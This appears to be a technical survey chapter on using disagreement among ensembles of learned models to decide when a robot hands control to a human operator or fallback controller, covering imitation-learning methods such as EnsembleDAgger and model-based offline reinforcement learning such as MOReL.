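# Handing Off Control When Models Disagree: Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning and Robotics

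## How disagreement between models decides who is in control

Robots that learn their behaviour from data tend to do well in situations that resemble the data and badly elsewhere, often with no outward sign that the situation is unfamiliar. One remedy is to train several models for the same job, compare their outputs while the robot works, and give control to a person or a simpler controller when the outputs differ too much. The set of models is called an ensemble, and each model is a member. The method is used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, and in imitation learning, where it learns by copying demonstrations.

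Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built such a system for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. They recorded 30 demonstrations, containing 2,687 moves, and trained five neural networks on them. At every step, each network outputs a next move for the arm. When the arm and ring are in positions much like those in the demonstrations, the five outputs are nearly the same and the arm moves on its own. When the arm strays from those positions, the outputs diverge. Once the spread between them passes a threshold, a human operator takes control and steers the arm until it is back in positions like those in the demonstrations.

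Disagreement here is a number that measures how far the ensemble members' outputs differ on the same input. The gate is the rule that compares this number with a threshold to determine who controls the robot, and the handoff is the transfer of control. The robot can hand off to a human or to a fallback controller, a simpler or more trusted program that brakes, holds still or follows a conventional plan.

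Hoque and colleagues call their system robot-gated because the robot decides when to ask for help. In a human-gated system the operator decides, and so has to watch the robot all the time, which is impractical for one person overseeing many robots. Robot gating removes that burden but depends on the robot asking at the right time. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, the central challenge in handing over control is identifying exactly when the robot must stop.

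### What the members predict

The state is the information about its situation that the robot uses to choose what to do. In the ring task it is a list of 51 numbers, including the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation. An action is what the robot does next, which in this task is five numbers specifying how to move, turn, and open or close the gripper. A policy takes a state and returns an action. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so a planner can test moves without the robot making them. A Q-function estimates the future reward, or the chance of success, if the robot takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. All three can be neural networks, and a builder can train an ensemble of any of them.

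Disagreement between models is useful to a gate mainly as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. An operator can help with this kind by supplying knowledge that the training data lack. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as the way a dropped ring bounces, and neither more data nor an operator can remove it.

### How members come to differ

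The modern form of the method goes back to deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed as an easy way to get uncertainty estimates out of neural networks. Researchers had long combined models to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to test whether ensembles of neural networks also give good uncertainty estimates, and to compare them with the leading methods of the time. Their recipe is to train $M$ networks independently, with $M = 5$ as the default, and average the predictions. For problems with a numerical answer, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and also a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the noise it expects. The variance of the combined prediction then splits into two parts:

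$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\right]$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The average of the $\sigma_m^2$ estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The bracket is the variance of the members' own predictions around $\mu_*$, which is zero when they all agree, and this is the part that a disagreement gate watches.

Many robotics ensembles drop the noise estimate and train each member only to minimise squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked less well on a toy problem of 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$. They compared estimates of total uncertainty, including noise, so their result is weaker evidence against a gate that uses only the disagreement between members.

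Networks with the same architecture and data would come out identical if they also started from the same weights and trained on the data in the same order. To make the members of an ensemble differ, builders start each one from different random weights and shuffle its data separately. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), a method for offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction during training, relied on those differences alone for its ensemble of dynamics models.

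Hoque and colleagues also gave each of their five networks its own bootstrapped sample of the demonstrations. Bootstrapping a dataset of $N$ items means drawing an item at random $N$ times and putting it back each time, so some items turn up several times and others never. A particular item turns up at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as $N$ grows. A full-sized sample of the 2,687 moves would therefore contain only about 1,700 different ones.

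The extra variety may not be worth that loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse, and that random starting weights plus shuffling were enough. But they used standard regression and image datasets and measured the quality of predictions, so their tests don't show whether bootstrapping is worthwhile with a few dozen robot demonstrations, when the aim is a well-timed handoff.

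Whatever makes the ensemble members differ, they should disagree mostly far from the training data. Training pushes every member towards the same answers at the data points, so they have little room to differ there or nearby. Far from the data, training does not constrain them, and their outputs depend on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights. Similarly, five curves drawn through the same dots stay close together among the dots and spread apart past the last one.

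Lakshminarayanan and colleagues checked this by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The ensemble's combined prediction was more uncertain on the letters, and this uncertainty increased with the size of the ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that randomly switches off parts of a single network, stayed highly confident about some of the letters. The networks in the ensemble disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. The paper also suggested that a classifier with low confidence could hand off to a human or a simpler model.

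### Two formulas for disagreement

Suppose each member $m$ returns a list of $D$ numbers for an input $x$, and write $f_{m,d}(x)$ for the $d$-th of them. Hoque and colleagues take the variance of each component across the members and then average over the components:

$$u_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_{m,d}(x) - \bar f_d(x)\right)^2$$

where $\bar f_d(x)$ is the members' average for component $d$. Kidambi and colleagues use the largest distance between any two members instead:

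$$u_{\max}(x) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(x) - f_j(x)\rVert_2$$

The double bars mean straight-line distance. In *ThriftyDAgger*, $f$ is a proposed action, and in *MOReL* it is a predicted next state, but either formula works on either kind of output.

This example uses invented numbers to show how they behave. Five members each propose how many centimetres a gripper should move right and forward, once in a state like the training data and once in a state unlike it.

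| Member | Familiar state (right, forward) | Unfamiliar state (right, forward) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| B | 2.1, 1.0 | 3.0, 0.0 |
| C | 1.9, 1.1 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| D | 2.0, 0.9 | 2.0, −1.0 |
| E | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 3.0 |
| Average | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Variance, averaged over components | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| Largest distance | 0.22 | 4.0 |

In the unfamiliar state, the rightward proposals differ from their average by 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, which gives a variance of 2/5 = 0.4. The forward proposals differ by 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2, which gives 10/5 = 2.0. The mean of the two variances is 1.2. The proposals of members D and E are the farthest apart, at 4 cm. A variance threshold anywhere between 0.004 and 1.2 separates the two states. The average proposal is the same in both, so a robot that executed it without checking the spread would make the same move in each.

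The formulas behave differently when only a few members dissent. If four members propose (2.0, 1.0) and the fifth proposes (2.0, 3.0), the largest distance is 2.0 and the variance is 0.32. If one of the four switches to (2.0, 3.0), the largest distance is still 2.0, but the variance rises to 0.48. The largest distance therefore suits a builder who wants one dissenter to be enough to trigger a handoff. Adding members to the ensemble can only increase this distance or leave it unchanged, so a threshold chosen for four members will trigger at least as often with ten.

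Averaging can hide disagreement when outputs have many components. If one model dissents in only one of ten components, a variance of 0.64 in that component becomes an average of 0.064. Both formulas also add components regardless of their units, so a builder whose actions mix centimetres with degrees has to rescale them first.

### The gate as a loop

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a robot's operation as a closed cycle. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, controllers carry it out, and new measurements inform the next decision. The gate operates after the model selects an action and before the controllers carry it out.

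1. The robot observes the current state.
2. Every member computes its output for that state.
3. The gate computes the disagreement.
4. The gate compares the disagreement with the threshold.
5. Below the threshold, the learned policy acts. Above it, control passes to the operator or the fallback controller. The cycle then starts again.

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) applied this comparison to imitation learning and named it the doubt rule. The learned policy may act only if the variance of its members' actions is at most a constant $\chi$. They added a second condition, that the members' average action lie within a set distance of the expert's. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the same two conditions, but with the standard deviation in place of the variance. The second condition can be checked during training, when an expert supplies an action at every step. A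 robot working alone has no expert to compare with, so the decision has to depend much more on disagreement.

The builder of an ensemble must first decide what its members predict, because ensembles of policies, dynamics models and Q-functions flag different problems. A learning system may seek out states where the members disagree strongly, because new data teach the most in unfamiliar states, while a deployed robot should usually stop there. The builder must also keep the members from failing together and run all $M$ of them, with $M$ times as many parameters as a single network, before the robot's next command is due.

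The builder then sets the threshold according to the intervention budget, which is how much help is available. Hoque and colleagues asked for interventions at about 1% of time steps and derived the thresholds from that figure. A threshold set too low produces false alarms, which are handoffs in cases where the policy would have succeeded alone. The builder also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. *AutoIntervene* (2026), which concerns robots that plan several actions at a time, describes a problem with using a single threshold for both decisions. Soon after the operator returns control, the score can rise past the threshold again and send control back to the operator. Finally, the builder has to test whether the alarm predicts failure, and whether the lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure, is long enough for someone to act.

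### From disagreement to danger

The method assumes that disagreement tracks error and that error tracks danger. Either link can break.

Members can agree and be wrong, since networks with similar training often make the same mistake. In the letter experiment, agreement was highest for the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1, although no digit label could be right for a letter. Low disagreement showed only that the input resembled the training data. Members can also disagree when each proposes a good action. There are several good ways to grasp a cup, for example, and Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use this case in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* to argue that uncertainty about low-level actions does not always correspond to task failure. A gate that reacts to such variety can interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

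Menda and colleagues base the step from error to danger on how experts behave. Experts prefer paths that avoid failure and rarely come near it, so a state unlike any the expert visited probably lies closer to failure. This is plausible for a car drifting towards a wall, since an expert would have kept some distance. It works less well for states that are risky but unavoidable, such as Hoque and colleagues' example of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. Every demonstration passes through that state, so the ensemble members may agree closely there, yet a small error does harm. Conversely, a gripper crossing empty space can stray far from its path without harming anything.

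For this reason Hoque and colleagues added a Q-function that estimates the chance of finishing the task, and their gate hands off control if either this estimate or the disagreement crosses its threshold. When they removed the Q-function and trained with disagreement alone, the policy completed the ring task unaided in 49 of 100 trials, against 73 for the full system. With an operator on call at execution time, the version without the Q-function succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the full system in all 20, but this is too few trials to tell the two gates apart. The Q-function clearly improved what the robot learned from interventions, but there is little evidence that it made the handoffs safer.

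Similarly, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent that judges its plans by the lowest expected reward under any of its most probable models of the world. The agent defers to a mentor when the mentor's estimated value exceeds that worst case by a random margin. Because the agent compares expected rewards, it doesn't need a separate step to convert disagreement between models into an estimate of danger. However, Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing its decisions exactly is intractable.

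## Disagreement about the action in imitation learning

In behavioural cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, an expert performs a task while a computer records every state and the action the expert chose there. A network then learns to predict the action from the state, usually by minimising the squared difference between its output and the expert's action. Cloning needs no reward, so it suits tasks that a person can demonstrate more easily than score. However, small errors carry the robot away from its training data, and most gates that compare the actions of several cloned policies grew out of attempts to fix this weakness.

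### Small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy errs in one of every 1,000 states that the expert visits, and the task takes 100 steps. If one mistake never led to another, the robot would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. But each action changes the next state. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere the expert never went, where the network has no training examples, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. If every step after the first mistake is wrong, the average rises to about 4.9 mistakes per run. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to about 19, nearly four times as many.

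*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy with error probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps.

How much errors compound depends on whether the robot can recover from them. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over immediately after it. Over a task of $T$ steps, a policy that errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself then costs at most $uT\epsilon$ more than the expert. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. Handoffs are limited in the same way, because an operator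 who takes over after an error can rescue the run only if the error was recoverable.

### Expert labels where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The policy in training, called the learner, first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. In each later round the learner controls the robot, either alone or with the expert acting on a random share of the steps, which shrinks each round. The expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken there. The learner then trains again on these labelled states and all the earlier ones.

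Ross and colleagues compared behavioral cloning with DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A human steered as the expert, and each round added about 1,000 examples. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance. A Mario trained by behavioral cloning often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get out. DAgger produced such examples. Mario traveled slightly farther on average when the expert took a shrinking share of the steps (3,030) than when the learner acted alone after the first round (2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that a stuck Mario fills the dataset with near-copies of one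 state, and that an occasional expert move frees him to reach new ones.

DAgger has two drawbacks outside games. It puts a half-trained policy in control of the robot, and it needs an expert label for every state. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) adds that a person cannot steer well when the car does not respond, so the labels get worse. Later variants therefore add a rule that decides at each step whether the learner or the expert acts.

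### SafeDAgger's discrepancy rule

In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho let the learner act only when its action is close to the expert's:

$$\lVert a_{\text{learner}} - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau$$

Menda and colleagues later named this the discrepancy rule. Applying it directly saves the expert no work, because the gate needs the expert's action to decide whether to call the expert. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the learner's internal image features whether the learner would break the rule.

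The SafeDAgger experiments used a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program that could read the exact positions of the other cars, while the learner saw only camera images. The safety test compared only their steering angles, on a scale from −1 to 1. It limited the squared difference to $\tau = 0.0025$, which allows a steering difference of 0.05. About 78% of the training examples passed. A learner trained by cloning drove poorly alone but completed its laps without fault when the safety policy could switch to the expert program, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without help.

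The handoffs in this test were easier than real ones because the program took over instantly and was never distracted. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict the learner's deviation one second ahead, which would give a human some warning, and report a similar trend for it. But the safety policy is a single network, so its predictions in unfamiliar states are also guesses. Zhang and Cho expect it to hold up better than the learner because it trains on separate data and has a simpler job, such as telling a crowded road from an empty one.

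### EnsembleDAgger step by step

Menda and colleagues objected to the discrepancy rule, even in an ideal version where the expert's action is always known, because how far the learner can safely stray from the expert depends on the state. A steering error that is harmless in the middle of an empty road can cause a crash beside a wall. A single $\tau$ is therefore too strict in open space, too lax near danger, or both.

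Their algorithm, EnsembleDAgger, replaces the single learner with an ensemble and runs as follows.

1. The expert performs the task alone, and every member trains on the recording.
2. In each later round, every member proposes an action at each step. The gate computes the average $\bar a$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the proposals.
3. The expert also supplies its action, $a_{\text{expert}}$.
4. The gate applies the discrepancy rule, $\lVert \bar a - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau$, and the doubt rule, $\sigma^2 \le \chi$.
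5. If both hold, the robot executes $\bar a$. Otherwise it executes the expert's action.
6. Whoever acted, the dataset gains the state with the expert's action as its label. The members train again at the end of the round.

Because experts tend to avoid danger, the doubt rule uses variance as a proxy for closeness to danger, which the robot cannot measure. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink smoothly as doubt rises. Menda and colleagues tried a version of this but chose two fixed thresholds, which are easier to interpret.

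The discrepancy rule needs the doubt rule mainly because the learner can agree with the expert by chance. Far from the training data, a network's output is arbitrary and will match the expert's action at some points. The discrepancy there is zero, although the learner has learned nothing and may be badly wrong a moment later. Suppose five ensemble members propose torques of −0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in an unfamiliar state where the expert would choose 0.1. Their average is also 0.1, so the discrepancy rule lets the learner act. Their variance is 0.41, so a doubt rule with a threshold of 0.05 hands control to the expert.

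### Tests on a pendulum and a simulated runner

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, so they could plot every state in which a rule let the learner act. The ensemble had ten networks, and the expert was a hand-derived controller. They set the thresholds so that both rules let the learner act in the same fixed share of all states. Under the doubt rule, these states lay around the training data. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered, and some lay in dangerous regions where the learner and the expert agreed by accident.

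They then fixed the thresholds in advance, as they would have to be in practice, and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could no longer stabilise it. The doubt rule, with $\chi = 0.001$, had no failures in any round and produced the better learner. Both settings of the discrepancy rule led to some failures. The stricter setting led to fewer, but the learner learned less.

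Even with no failures in thirty repetitions, the true failure rate in any one round could be as high as about 10%. The discrepancy rule also let the learner act in a region many times larger than the doubt rule did at these settings. The doubt rule's caution may partly explain why it had no failures, but the test with equal allowances suggests that the choice of states mattered too.

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 numbers in its observation and six in its action. The ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds, each adding one run of at most 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and repeated each setting 100 times. They scored the learner running alone and the learner and expert together under the rule. For the same loss in the combined score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Requiring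 both rules at once always improved the combined score, and at one of the five settings it gave a slightly better learner than the doubt rule alone. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the combined score is only a stand-in for safety because the task has no defined failure, so the results are better evidence about learning than about handoffs.

These results suggest that the doubt rule, which a robot can apply without an expert, is also more useful than the discrepancy rule. But it cannot detect when a learner is confidently wrong in a familiar state, so Menda and colleagues kept the discrepancy rule as well.

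### Dangerous states that look familiar

Menda and colleagues name two limits of their method. One involves states that are familiar but risky, which they call bottlenecks, such as when a utensil is close to a person's mouth. The ensemble members agree in these states, so the doubt rule leaves the learner in control.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem during training without measuring uncertainty. A person marks the parts of one demonstration where the gripper is near or touching the object. The learner's actions never run in those parts, and an automated assistant acts instead, or a human if failure is imminent. This works while an assistant is available, but a finished policy that has to do the whole task must also act in those parts.

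The other limit is that Menda and colleagues offer no method for choosing $\tau$ and $\chi$. *CubeDAgger* explains that $\chi$ is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how far apart differently initialised members will end up, even when all actions share a common scale. It therefore chooses the threshold first and adds a term to the training objective that pushes even the member farthest from the expert's action to within the threshold distance of it. If every member lies that close, their standard deviation cannot exceed the threshold. A lower limit stops all the members from matching the expert exactly, which would remove the benefit of having an ensemble. The constraint applies only to recorded states, so the spread in unfamiliar states still depends on chance.

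### When several actions are good

Variance also misleads when a task has more than one good solution, so Menda and colleagues rely heavily on their assumption that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

Imagine a robot 2 metres from an obstacle that is 1 metre wide. Half the demonstrations turn 30° left and half turn 30° right. A turn of 30° carries the robot about 1.15 metres to the side by the time it reaches the obstacle, which is enough to clear it. A network trained on squared error has to give one answer $a$, and its average error is

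$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-30)^2 = a^2 + 900,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$. The best answer by this measure is to drive straight at the obstacle. If every member trains well on all the data, every member gives that answer, and the gate sees agreement.

The ensemble members can also split when each trains on a small sample of the demonstrations. One may see mostly left turns and another mostly right turns, so each commits to a side. The table shows invented proposals from five members, in degrees, with negative values for left.

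| Situation | Proposals | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good routes, members split | −30, −30, −30, 30, 30 | −6 | 864 |
| Unfamiliar state, members guessing | −40, −15, 5, 20, 45 | 3 | 846 |
| Two good routes, members averaging | 0, 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the top two rows, no variance threshold can stop the robot when the members are guessing but let it continue when they have learned two safe routes, because the variance is higher in the second case. Where the members have averaged the routes, the variance is close to zero and the robot crashes. In the top row, each proposal is safe by itself, but their average moves the robot only 0.21 metres to the side, so it hits the obstacle. Having a gate stop that robot would be right, but only because the robot's builder chose to execute the average.

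The median proposal in the top row is 30° left, which clears the obstacle. *CubeDAgger* replaces the average with a value that can lie anywhere from the median to the midpoint of the extremes, depending on how the proposals are distributed. When they form two opposed clusters, its formula gives a value near the midpoint. With equal weights on the five proposals, the robot would turn about 0.4° left and still crash.

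The problem also arises when a robot mixes its own action with a person's, since blending a left turn with a right turn causes the same collision. During corrections, *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the two actions at every step, in proportions that depend on how similar they are and how uncertain the robot is.

Excess alarms would fit this account. In a task where a robot picked up and placed a cup, Yuan and colleagues measured an intervention rate of 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and chose when to step in.

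### Policies that can represent several actions

Diffusion policies offer a way to keep both routes. Such a policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over many small steps. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, write each step as

$$a_{k-1} = \alpha\left(a_k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, a_k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

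Here $a_k$ is the action with $k$ steps of noise still to remove, $o$ is the robot's observation, $\epsilon_\theta$ is a network that predicts the noise, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are scaling constants, and the last term adds a small amount of fresh noise. Each run starts from different noise, so the same policy can turn left on some runs and right on others while seldom driving down the middle.

This removes the crash but changes what disagreement means. In *WISER-RL* (2026), the gate measures the expected difference between two action sequences drawn independently from one policy. If the policy is equally likely to go left or right, the two sequences go opposite ways half the time, even if it has learned both routes well. In replays of runs from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this trigger could identify failing runs from about step 50 early in training. Later in training, it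 also flagged some successful runs in which the policy was uncertain.

*VR-DAgger* (2026) also uses diffusion policies because they can represent several good corrections. It estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and selects the most uncertain stretches of a run for a person to correct. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), an earlier version of EnsembleDAgger, had already used dropout in place of an ensemble in imitation learning.

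Empleo and colleagues train a full ensemble of diffusion policies to insert a surgical needle, and return control to the surgeon when the ensemble's uncertainty is too high. They use an ensemble because the uncertainty estimates of generative models tend to be too low in unfamiliar situations. A separate safety filter on the robot's velocity keeps the movement within fixed limits even if the uncertainty check misses a problem. In a suturing simulator, they dropped the needle and moved the camera and the practice tissue. The policy coped with these disturbances, and they report that the ensemble could detect situations outside its training data.

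An ensemble of diffusion policies can also raise false alarms if the gate takes only one action from each member. Suppose all five members have learned both routes and sample between them at random. The expected variance of their five actions is 720 square degrees, which looks like epistemic uncertainty. If the gate instead draws 20 samples from each member and compares the members' averages, the expected variance falls to 36, because members that have learned the same routes have similar averages. This mirrors the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep ensembles. The method requires 100 runs of the noise-removal process per decision, and the robot must still execute a single sample, because an average would hit the obstacle.

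*AutoIntervene* does not use an ensemble. It stores the camera images and actions from the training runs, finds the stored moments that look most like the present one, and measures how far the policy's proposed actions are from the closest actions recorded at those moments. A plan to pass on the left scores well as long as enough of the retrieved demonstrations passed on the left, whatever the others did. In nine real tasks with a two-armed robot, the method led to higher success rates and less operator time than letting a person decide when to intervene. This result does not show how it would compare with an ensemble.

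### Switching controllers in a chemistry laboratory

Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the fullest recent test of a gate on action variance in *SAFE-CHEM*. A simulated robot arm performs three laboratory tasks: lifting a vial or beaker, moving it from one instrument to another, and inserting a vial into a rack. For each task they recorded 10 human demonstrations, used software to expand them into 4,000, and trained 15 recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps. Each network was trained on a random quarter of the data. The robot executes the average of the networks' actions.

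The gate has a separate variance threshold for each of the seven action components. Each threshold is the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of that component's variance during successful runs of the ensemble without handoff. A component is flagged when its variance repeatedly exceeds its threshold within a window of 9 or 10 steps, about a fifth of a second. If more than two components are flagged, control passes to a slower, rule-based fallback controller.

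The detector separated failed runs from successful ones best when it required eight high readings per window. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for moving and 0.87 for insertion, out of a maximum of 1. When it required only one high reading, its F1 score was 0.67, the score a detector would get by flagging every run if half of them failed.

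The next table gives success rates in per cent from three batches of 100 episodes, with ten members in the ensemble.

| Task | One policy | Ensemble, no handoff | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 75.7 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Pick and place | 67.7 | 69.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 86.4 |
| Insertion | 21.3 | 55.0 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 58.0 |

The best threshold differed by task. Lifting did best with the loosest threshold and insertion with the strictest, which triggered the fallback controller most often. Adding ensemble members did not always help. Without handoffs, insertion success fell from 55% with ten members to 42% with fifteen. Jones and colleagues suspect that larger ensembles produce smaller movements, so the robot runs out of time. Averaging actions that point in different directions would shrink the movements, but they did not test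 this explanation.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the gate's timing, because Jones and colleagues give no success rate for the fallback controller working alone. Much of the improvement might come from that controller being more reliable. Without handoffs, most of the ensembles' failures at lifting were timeouts, often because the robot never began to grasp. Handing over a stalled robot raises the success rate but does not prevent an accident.

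The safety results are weaker. Jones and colleagues counted a safety failure whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it beyond 45°. On insertion, a single policy did so in 62.3% of episodes. Ensembles reduced the rate, but adding the gate did not reduce it further, and between 22.7% and 34.7% of episodes with the gate still ended in a safety failure. In the lifting task, control sometimes switched at a bad moment and the fallback controller tipped the object over. Jones and colleagues also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without further training, but report no success rates for that test.

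Some insertion failures never triggered the gate. A vial could sit slightly wrong in the rack while the variance stayed below the threshold, and the fallback controller could not always reset it. More often the robot let go of a vial at an angle. The rack supports only half the vial's height, so the vial toppled out, and neither controller could then complete the task.

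## Disagreement about the next state in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, the ensemble members predict the next state rather than an action. Developers train a dynamics model on recorded states, actions and rewards, then use it to train a policy. In each simulated run, called a rollout, the policy starts from a recorded state and picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats for some number of steps. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its total reward over many rollouts.

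Comparing predicted states avoids the false alarms that can arise when several actions are good, because accurate dynamics models agree on the state each action leads to.

### Why training finds the model's errors

Every learned model overrates some actions and underrates others. Training a policy favours actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to pick the overrated ones. Suppose 100 plans each have a true reward of 10, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will have a predicted reward of about 12.5 but a true reward of 10. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 plans, and a neural network's errors can be much larger far from its training data, so the search can favour states where the model is least accurate. Researchers call this model exploitation.

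In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car, but the data did not show what happens when the car enters one of two forbidden regions. When the imagined car drove into that region, the model's next prediction placed it somewhere safe. Training a policy in this model would not teach it to avoid the region.

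If the robot can keep collecting data, model exploitation partly corrects itself. The policy steers the robot to the overrated state, the robot records what happens there, and the next version of the model learns from the recording. Some methods reward disagreement to gather such data. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so the error remains until someone deploys the policy. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore argues that online and offline methods must treat unfamiliar states differently.

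Kidambi and colleagues measured the effect of exploitation on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A policy trained in a learned model with no safeguard had a return, or total reward, of 3,656 in the model but 2,810 in the true simulator. On Hopper and two other simulated robots, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred training updates. Even so, the method without a safeguard often did as well as the best earlier offline methods that used no dynamics model.

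### How MOReL marks unknown territory

MOReL tries to prevent exploitation by ending a rollout when the ensemble members disagree too much. It works as follows.

1. Four networks train on the same dataset. Each predicts how the state will change after an action.
2. For every recorded state and action, the program computes the largest distance between any two members' predictions, the $u_{\max}$ defined earlier. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances.
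3. The builder sets the threshold to $\mu + \beta\sigma$. Kidambi and colleagues tuned $\beta$ between zero and the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset.
4. During a rollout, the program computes the disagreement for every state and action that the policy reaches. If it is at or below the threshold, the pair counts as known and the rollout continues.
5. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the pair counts as unknown and leads to HALT. This is an invented state with no way out, and it gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.
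6. Reinforcement learning trains the policy in this altered model, which Kidambi and colleagues call pessimistic.

With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, so a reward of −1 at every step forever adds up to −100. In practice, the program ends the rollout early and gives a single large negative reward instead of simulating an endless stay in HALT.

In the walking and running tasks that Kidambi and colleagues used, the size of this penalty mattered little as long as it was not a bonus. Rewards in those tasks are mostly positive, so the policy already loses future reward when a rollout ends. But in a task that gives a negative reward for every step until the robot finishes, ending the rollout without a penalty would avoid further negative rewards, and training could push the policy towards unknown states.

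Kidambi and colleagues also varied the threshold on Hopper. The table expresses it as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Return in the true simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt | 3,656 | 2,810 |

A strict threshold ends many rollouts early, which makes training slow or noisy and produces a poor policy. A loose threshold lets the policy exploit the model's errors, so its return in the model is higher than its true return. The best result came from a threshold at which nothing in the dataset would trigger a halt. These results come from only one task and don't include the spread across repeated runs.

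These halts happen only in imagined rollouts during training. Once training ends, the policy can run on the robot without the ensemble, the threshold or HALT. Training makes the policy less likely to head for unfamiliar states, but if the robot reaches one anyway, for example because someone pushes it, MOReL has no mechanism for handing off control.

### The lower bound and the cost of the unknown

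Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the pessimistic model cannot exceed its true return by more than an allowance for model error. A builder can therefore treat the pessimistic return, minus this allowance, as a floor under real performance. In symbols, for any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_p(\pi) - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,D_0 - \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

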